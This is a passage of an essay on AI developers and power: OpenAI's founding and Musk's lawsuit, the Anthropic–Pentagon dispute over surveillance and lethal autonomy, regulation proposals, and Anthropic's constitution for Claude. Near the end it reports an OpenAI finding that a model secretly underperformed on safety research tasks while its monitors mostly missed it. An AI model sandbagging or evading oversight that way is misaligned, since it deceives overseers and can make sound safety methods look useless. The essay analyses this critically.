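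OpenAI chose which messages to publish while Musk was suing it, so the selection favours the company. Musk had written that his initial control would "change quickly" and that he expected to end up with about a quarter of the influence on a board of sixteen. Even so, the other founders deserve credit for turning him down to avoid giving one person too much power, because they had told him that joining forces with him offered the best chance of success.

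But refusing Musk did not slow them down. In January 2018 Brockman wrote that they weren't willing to destroy the world in a "down-to-the-wire race", and that it wouldn't matter who won if everyone died. In the same email he proposed designing their own chips, building a huge data centre and growing from about 40 people at the start of 2017 to 900 by the end of 2020. In its charter, published that April, OpenAI promised to stop competing with and start helping any safety-conscious project that came close to AGI before it did. That is the kind of stopping rule the Manhattan Project lacked, but OpenAI would judge for itself whether a rival qualified.

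### The next two laboratories

Musk left OpenAI's board in 2018. In 2021, Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela and several colleagues who had left OpenAI founded Anthropic, saying that they wanted to put safety first. They argued that if powerful AI is coming anyway, it is better to have careful developers at the frontier than to leave it to others. In March 2023, Musk started xAI and signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems.

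Musk sued OpenAI in 2024. At the trial in Oakland two years later, he testified that he had wanted OpenAI to be a "counterpoint" to Google. *Worries about AI's risks to humanity loom over the trial* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) reports that each side said it had wanted AGI to be free of any one person's control and accused the other of seeking that control. The judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, told the lawyers that Musk was building a company in exactly the same field despite the risks he described. The AI researcher Stuart Russell, a witness for Musk, said the winner-take-all struggle was itself a threat to humanity.

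In his lawsuit against OpenAI, Musk accused Altman and Brockman of breaching a charitable trust and unjustly enriching themselves. Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reports that nine jurors took less than two hours to decide, unanimously, that he had waited too long to sue. The jury was only advisory, but the judge agreed and dismissed the case, including a claim that Microsoft had helped OpenAI breach the trust. The verdict, on 18 May 2026, left open whether OpenAI had abandoned its mission. The jurors also didn't consider the company's argument that Musk had himself behaved improperly by trying to hire away its staff for a rival, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*. Musk's lawyer said he would appeal.

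### Did the new laboratories help?

The founders worried about two dangers that call for opposite remedies. Having more competitors makes it harder for one person or company to control AGI, because none of them can easily dominate the rest. But it may also make it more likely that somebody will build AGI carelessly and cause a disaster, because there are more developers who could do so and each has less time to be careful.

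Founding a laboratory that is safer than its rival can still raise the total risk. Suppose, using invented figures, that the leading laboratory has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, and a more careful group founds a second one with a 5% chance. If both carry on independently, the chance that neither causes a catastrophe is 0.9 × 0.95, or 85.5%, so the total risk rises from 10% to 14.5%. To break even, the newcomers would have to cut the first laboratory's risk to about 5% too, perhaps by inventing safety methods that it adopts, or have a nearly even chance of pushing it out of the race.

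Founders can point to some influence of this kind. In September 2023 Anthropic published a policy that required stronger safeguards for models with more dangerous capabilities. OpenAI published its own version that December, and Google DeepMind published one in May 2024. Outside researchers had also been working on the idea, so Anthropic doesn't deserve all the credit. The policies are also voluntary, and companies can weaken them. Founders also argue that they can't study the dangers of the most advanced systems without building them, and that governments listen more to people who build them. Amodei's 2026 proposals for slowing the whole field down got attention partly because he runs a leading AI company.

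The evidence that new laboratories sped up AI development is at least as strong. OpenAI competed with DeepMind for researchers from its first day, and in 2017 Sutskever wanted it to have the best AI results every year and an "overwhelming hardware advantage". After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Google rushed out a competitor within months. Anthropic had trained an early version of its chatbot, Claude, in spring 2022 and kept it for research. It released Claude in March 2023, after ChatGPT had narrowed the gap between Claude and publicly available AI.

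Anthropic's founders could fairly say that the technology was coming anyway, since their restraint hadn't stopped anyone. But the company that went ahead was OpenAI, whose founders had given the same reason for starting it. The prediction that somebody else will build AGI becomes more likely to come true each time someone acts on it. Nobody can know what would have happened without OpenAI, and Google might have moved just as fast once it saw how much money there was in chatbots. On the evidence so far, the new laboratories have made a single AI dictator less likely but have also sped up the race, and it is hard to say which effect matters more.

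### Seeking power for good reasons

Rivals usually can't tell whether a protector means well, so they respond to what she does. Richard Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI, applied this to people who work to prevent disasters from AI in *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies* (2024). He called the AI safety community "structurally power-seeking", meaning it tends to do things that greatly increase its power. His examples were raising large sums of money, seeking influence in governments and companies, recruiting students and trying to keep research secret. He said this didn't make its members selfish or their plans wrong, and that nobody can get anything done without seeking some power. But he thought the community sought power more than most advocacy groups do, because it feels great urgency, cares mainly about results and recruits from a narrow elite.

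He also argued that others resist people who accumulate power, whatever their motives. People often invent noble reasons for power they already want, so it makes sense for outsiders to look at who gains. He thought this helped explain hostile journalism, complaints about billionaire donors and a movement that campaigns for faster, more open AI development. As AI becomes more important, he expected people who are extremely good at winning power struggles to join in. He advised safety advocates, who had already helped found three leading AI companies, to rely more on informing the public and on preventing anyone from gaining too much power.

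Several readers replied that Ngo's own employer was trying to gain more power than any group in history, and that much of what he called power-seeking was an attempt to stop it. Ngo answered that everyone already expects companies to seek power and distrusts them for it. That is partly true, but someone who asks a government to restrict AI gains much less power than a company that builds AGI. Ngo thought such rules would still give safety experts a say in which AI systems anyone may release, and outsiders would notice.

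Others doubted Ngo's comparison with other advocacy groups, for which he gave no measurements, and pointed out that the Gates Foundation has great wealth and influence without provoking a similar defensive reaction. Supporters of faster AI might have opposed safety advocates no matter how modestly the advocates behaved, because the two groups want different things. A later reviewer on the page of *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies* accepted Ngo's facts but saw little practical value in the post. The reviewer thought American politics would polarise around AI as soon as enough voters cared about it, so cooperative manners would make little difference.

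Ngo left OpenAI in late 2024. In *Third-wave AI safety needs sociopolitical thinking* (Ngo, March 2025), he listed harms that the AI safety community might cause. It could speed up AI development, or concentrate control over AI so much that an AI takeover becomes easier. He compared it with the environmental movement, which he blamed for climate change because it had opposed nuclear power, though he told his audience to discount his more provocative claims by about 20%. He didn't want guilt-ridden people with a sense of "heroic responsibility" in charge of sensitive decisions.

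In his 2024 post, Ngo explained why that sense of responsibility can be dangerous. People who think it is their job to *ensure* a good outcome will try to control others, because others might be unreasonable enough to spoil the plan. This provokes resistance, which worries them more, so they seek even more control. Ngo suggested aiming instead for contributions that make a good outcome more likely if the rest of the world cooperates.

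The same thing happens to Ash and Birch. If Ash feels obliged to rule out the worst result, it will race however much it trusts Birch, because racing never scores less than 4 and waiting might score 0. Ash will race even if it is 95% confident that Birch will wait, when waiting would score 9.5 on average and racing only 7.8. If Birch feels the same obligation, both will race and score 4.

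## Refusing, persuading and overriding

A person can refuse to take part in a race like that, as Joseph Rotblat did when he left Los Alamos. He didn't impose his choice on the Allies, because the laboratory had plenty of other physicists. If he had been the only person who could make the bomb work, his leaving would have decided the matter for everyone.

The best-known account of principled disobedience is in John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971). Rawls defined civil disobedience as a public, nonviolent and conscientious breach of the law, usually meant to change a law or policy. The protester appeals to a sense of justice that she thinks the majority shares. She acts openly and accepts the legal penalty, which helps show that she is sincere and still respects the law in general. Rawls thought this was justified in a nearly just society when the injustice was serious and clear and ordinary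 appeals had failed. He added that if many groups had equally good grounds to break the law, they might need to hold back, because all acting at once could destroy respect for the law.

Conscientious refusal is disobeying a direct order, as when a pacifist won't serve in the army. He may have no hope of changing anyone's mind, and his reasons may be religious ones the majority doesn't share, but the authorities know what he is doing. Rawls called such disobedience *conscientious evasion* when it was hidden. His example was secretly breaking the laws that required Americans to return escaped slaves, and few people would now blame those who broke them.

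Rawls accepted that each person has to decide alone whether disobedience is justified, and may decide wrongly. But he thought the electorate as a whole was the final judge. His protester therefore leaves other people able to reject her view, which is the main difference between her and a guardian.

### When a refusal decides for everyone

Rawls's pacifist withholds something the state can get from other people. A surgeon who won't perform a legal operation is in a similar position if her city has ten other surgeons. If she is the only surgeon within two hundred miles, the same refusal determines whether her patients can have the operation, even though her reasons haven't changed.

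In 2022 Ukraine asked Elon Musk to switch on his Starlink satellite service around Crimea so it could attack the Russian fleet at Sevastopol. By his own account, Musk refused because he didn't want his company to be complicit in a major act of war. Nobody else could provide the coverage, so by declining to help he also made a military decision for a country at war.

How much a refusal controls others depends partly on how quickly they can replace what the refuser supplies. Many countries limit this control in essential services by requiring workers to give notice of a strike or maintain a minimum service. Similarly, a supplier can announce its limits before customers depend on it and help them switch to another supplier. Fixed limits also give the supplier less control, because customers can plan around a rule they know in advance. If they have to ask permission each time, the supplier takes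 part in every decision.

### The two uses Anthropic refused

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes their dispute with the company. Anthropic's terms for the military allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic couldn't see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do and had no technical means to stop it.

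In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. The company dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two. On 24 February 2026 the secretary of war, Pete Hegseth, gave its chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to agree. If Amodei refused, Hegseth would label the company a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. Amodei replied publicly that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree.

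On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company, and accused it of trying "to seize veto power" over military operations. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon.

Both sides thought they were protecting the public. The case for the Pentagon starts from democratic accountability, and is close to Estlund's question, "what makes you boss?" Voters can remove a president but not Amodei. Joel Thayer of AFPI, a think tank close to the Trump administration, says a company may decline the government's business, but may not become embedded in military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations". If the makers of aircraft, fuel and satellites all set their own limits, officers would have to fight under dozens of private rules that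 no legislature had approved. If the surveillance laws are too weak, Congress can change them.

The Pentagon also feared that Claude might fail soldiers who relied on it. Under Secretary Emil Michael warned of hidden biases in the model and the risk that Anthropic would disable or alter it during a battle. The Pentagon's January strategy, as quoted in the forum post *When the Court Said Orwellian*, held that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

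Anthropic could answer that it was not trying to run the military. It had tested Claude and thought it too unreliable to choose whom to kill, and a manufacturer is well placed to judge that. On surveillance, it argued that AI makes possible practices that existing law was not written to address. For example, an agency could use AI to combine millions of people's records into detailed profiles, which would once have taken more staff than any government had. The agency would then be watching the voters who are supposed to hold the government to account. PTI's *Anthropic-Pentagon Fight Raises AI Threat to Democracy’s Safeguard* (2026) adds that keeping a human in the chain of decisions before a lethal strike helps protect democracy, presumably because a person can refuse an unlawful order.

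Anthropic's conduct mostly meets Rawls's conditions for refusal. It broke no law, stated its limits openly and offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. It sued over the penalties, but a company can ask a court whether a penalty is lawful and still accept lawful ones. Hegseth told the company that he had many other vendors. If that was true, Anthropic had no veto. If replacing Claude would take months, as the government's six-month phase-out suggests, the refusal had more force, though Anthropic's offer to help with the move reduced that force.

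The best evidence for the Pentagon's charge is Michael's account of a meeting on 4 December 2025. He says Anthropic's leaders said that officials could call the company in real time to ask for an exception to one of its limits. Anthropic may have meant this as flexibility, but it would have let an executive approve or forbid a particular operation while it was under way, which would have given the company more control than a flat prohibition. Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in a military operation, but Amodei had confirmed before the government acted that the company did not object to that use.

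### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two different laws, so two courts reviewed his decisions. On 27 August 2026 Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled for the company on nearly all its claims. The law in her case covers the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system. Lin found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it, and had not given the company a hearing first. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, which left only its claim that it couldn't trust the company. Lin noted that Hegseth had threatened to declare Anthropic essential to national security days before he called it a threat. The day after the formal designation, Michael had emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal.

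On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one, in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) explains that the law at issue, a broader one from 2018, covers the risk that "any person" may manipulate a product to deny its function. The majority did not doubt the company's "noble intentions", but held that no bad motive is needed because the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why". Although Anthropic can't reach into a deployed model, it shapes each new version through training, and the Pentagon would need new versions. The majority also thought Hegseth had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its opinions.

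Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought that "manipulate", listed alongside words such as "sabotage", meant deceptive and subversive acts, and that Congress had not aimed the law at a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of limits on its product. Like Rawls, she gave weight to openness. She also warned that any replacement for Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. Frazier (2026) supports her reading in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, arguing that the majority relied on a dictionary when Congress's own words described a different threat.

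The two rulings don't strictly contradict each other, because the definitions differ, and the appeals court said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* reports that former security officials and Catholic theologians supported the request. On 20 November, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably agree.

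Whatever the law allows, neither side overrode the other just by declining to do business. Lin accepted that the Pentagon may choose its own suppliers, and Anthropic may choose its customers. Hegseth's order went further by telling contractors to cut ties with Anthropic even on non-military work. Carrying out his threat to compel the company would have overridden it in the plainest sense. Such compulsion isn't always wrong, since democracies conscript soldiers and requisition factories in wartime. But a government needs a legal power that fits the case, and it is hard to argue that a company is both indispensable and too dangerous to use.

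Anthropic's refusal kept Claude out of two kinds of work, but it couldn't protect any American from surveillance if another company agreed to help. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the appeals court. If every leading AI company adopted the same limits, Americans would have real protection, but together the companies would then hold something like the veto that Hegseth complained about. A company that wants everyone to follow its rule is better justified if it persuades Congress to make the rule law.

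### Asking for rules

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November 2026, Amodei proposed such laws on a different subject, the companies that build the most advanced AI. These companies would have to assess risks, submit to outside tests and audits, and admit evaluators who work inside the company with access like an employee's. The government could block dangerous training. The laws would also limit how fast AI systems may help build their successors, perhaps by requiring a wait of 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model works on the next one.

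He presents this as part of a "Race to the Top", in which one company's good practices push others to copy them. For example, he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them. He admits that the strategy works best for a company in the lead, and that being in the lead speeds up the whole field.

Asking Congress for a law seems to answer the objection that being correct doesn't give anyone the right to rule. Amodei claims to see a danger but leaves the decision to people who can say no, and so far many have. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports a chilly reception outside Anthropic. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture" (Axios, *AI leaders beg*, December 2026).

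Regulatory capture means that an industry gets the rules or the regulator to serve its own interests. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries generally obtain regulation for their own benefit. If required tests and audits cost $50 million a year, a company with revenue of $50 billion would spend 0.1% of its revenue on them, while one with revenue of $250 million would spend 20%. The large company might welcome the requirement despite the expense, because it would take a much larger share of its smaller competitors' revenue.

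Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous. But he points out that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow, is preparing to sell shares to the public, and boasts of a $30 trillion market. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, also wants regulation but doesn't want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it.

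These are good reasons to examine the proposals closely, but they don't show that the rules would be bad. Companies that oppose regulation also have money at stake. Asking who would gain from each rule is more useful. Exempting small companies would remove much of the unfairness in the cost of audits. The effect of the waiting period is less obvious. Suppose Anthropic is three months ahead of a rival, and each company must wait 75 days after building a much stronger model. Anthropic waits first, the rival waits when it reaches the same point, and the lead is still three months. If instead nobody could go further until a common date, the rival would use the time to catch up. A leader that argued for a common date would be harder to accuse of serving itself.

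How the asker persuades people matters too. Public arguments that others can check leave the decision with voters and legislators more fully than political spending does. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI regulation. Investors and executives on the other side had put together a much larger fund. Both were legal, and legislators remain free to vote as they like, but a company that pays to help elect them is also influencing who makes the decision.

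Asking for rules also doesn't justify what the company does before the rules exist. Amodei still thinks a general pause would be wrong, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI couldn't be built safely, but that leaves the company to judge when to stop. He announced that it had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (December 2026) that this would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. One company can't slow the field much alone, which supports his case for legislation. It also means the public is living with a risk it hasn't yet had a chance to accept or refuse.

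### A model that objects in secret

AI systems can also act on something like conviction. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that one of its models did worse work on some safety research without saying so. The drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts about the tasks. Some of the tasks sounded unpleasant, such as teaching other models to evade monitoring, and OpenAI thought that an open refusal would arguably have been right in many cases. Its monitors mostly missed the problem, and OpenAI didn't find the exact cause.

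Whether or not a model can have a conscience, its behaviour resembled what Rawls called conscientious evasion. The people who hid escaped slaves had a strong excuse for secrecy, because the authorities would have sent the slaves back. The model had no one to hide, and it could have declined the work. The researchers could then have explained its purpose, changed it or given it to someone else. Instead, the model in effect decided for them whether the research should succeed, by giving them poor results that looked honest. They might have concluded that a good safety method didn't work.

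The finding also makes part of the Pentagon's fear more credible. A model could fail its users for ethical reasons even if nobody at the company intended it. But this is a reason to test every supplier's models, since the one tested here came from OpenAI, which had taken the contract Anthropic lost.

### What Anthropic asks of Claude

In January 2026 Anthropic published a constitution for Claude, describing the character and values it tries to give the model through training. Under the constitution, Claude may disagree with anyone, including Anthropic, and may refuse seriously unethical work as a "conscientious objector". It can raise concerns, suggest an alternative, ask for further authorisation or decline. It should not deceive the people who oversee it, sabotage a task, secretly hold back effort, copy itself elsewhere, or resist being retrained or shut down.

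For now, Anthropic wants Claude to put this acceptance of oversight ahead of its other ethical judgments. Training is imperfect, so a model could have bad values without knowing it, and people need to be able to correct it. This is premise 3 of the guardian's argument, applied to a machine and left unproven. Anthropic admits that this means Claude won't resist oversight even when resisting would be right.

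The constitution's few absolute prohibitions also limit only what Claude itself does. For instance, Claude must never help anyone make a biological weapon, but it has no duty to use whatever means it can to stop others from making one. Claude can therefore always obey every prohibition at once by refusing, and none of them gives it a reason to override anyone.

Anthropic also forbids Claude to help anyone seize power illegitimately, even if the request comes from Anthropic. It argues that people who seized power this way have always needed "many hands", such as soldiers and officials, some of whom could refuse. AI could do their work and remove this check, so Claude should refuse as they might have. To judge whether power is legitimate, Claude should ask whether people are gaining it through a fair process, whether it remains subject to real checks, and whether they are acting openly. If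 Claude becomes persuaded that helping someone gain extreme power would be for the best, it should suspect that someone has manipulated it or that its reasoning has gone wrong. In 2008, Yudkowsky proposed a similar rule for people.

Replacing many officials with copies of one AI model can make it much less likely that anyone refuses to help with a plot. Suppose a plot needs 100 officials, each with an independent 5% chance of refusing. The chance that none refuses is 0.95 to the power of 100, or about 0.6%. Now suppose 100 copies of one model do the work instead, and the model has a 5% chance of refusing this kind of request. The copies will probably all behave alike, and if they do, the plot goes ahead 95% of the time. A model therefore has to refuse far more reliably than any single official to provide the same protection as all 100.

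Critics disagree about whether the constitution gives Claude too much independence or too little. The AI researcher Max Harms argued in his 2024 essay series *Corrigibility as Singular Target* that an AI's only goal should be to accept correction. On his view, an AI that also has its own values has a reason to look for ways to avoid correction. OpenAI's finding gives this worry some support, since that model's ethical doubts appeared alongside hidden resistance.

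Others could object that Claude may do too little. A human accountant who discovers a serious fraud can go to the police, but Anthropic asks Claude to basically rule out reporting wrongdoing to outsiders without authorisation. Anthropic argues that Claude's judgment isn't yet good enough, that mistakes could do great harm, and that society has no arrangements for handling such reports from an AI. These reasons are sensible while they hold, but Anthropic will have a large say in deciding when they stop holding.

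The promise that Claude won't help Anthropic seize power is especially hard to rely on. Anthropic writes the constitution, trains the model and can revise both. If the company committed extreme misconduct, Claude is supposed to stop helping and become passive, but also not to resist retraining, so the company could train the refusal out of it. The promise protects better against a few rogue employees than against the company as a whole. The constitution also covers only Anthropic's general-access models, and some of the company's specialised models don't fully fit it. Outsiders would need to inspect a model's training to know whether it would refuse, which is a good argument for the embedded evaluators Amodei proposes, provided Anthropic doesn't choose them.

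Publishing the document at least lets customers see the intended limits before they depend on Claude. But every copy of Claude is likely to give much the same answer, whereas one soldier may refuse an order that another would obey. As more offices, hospitals and armies rely on one model, its refusals will work more like rules its developer has made for all of them.
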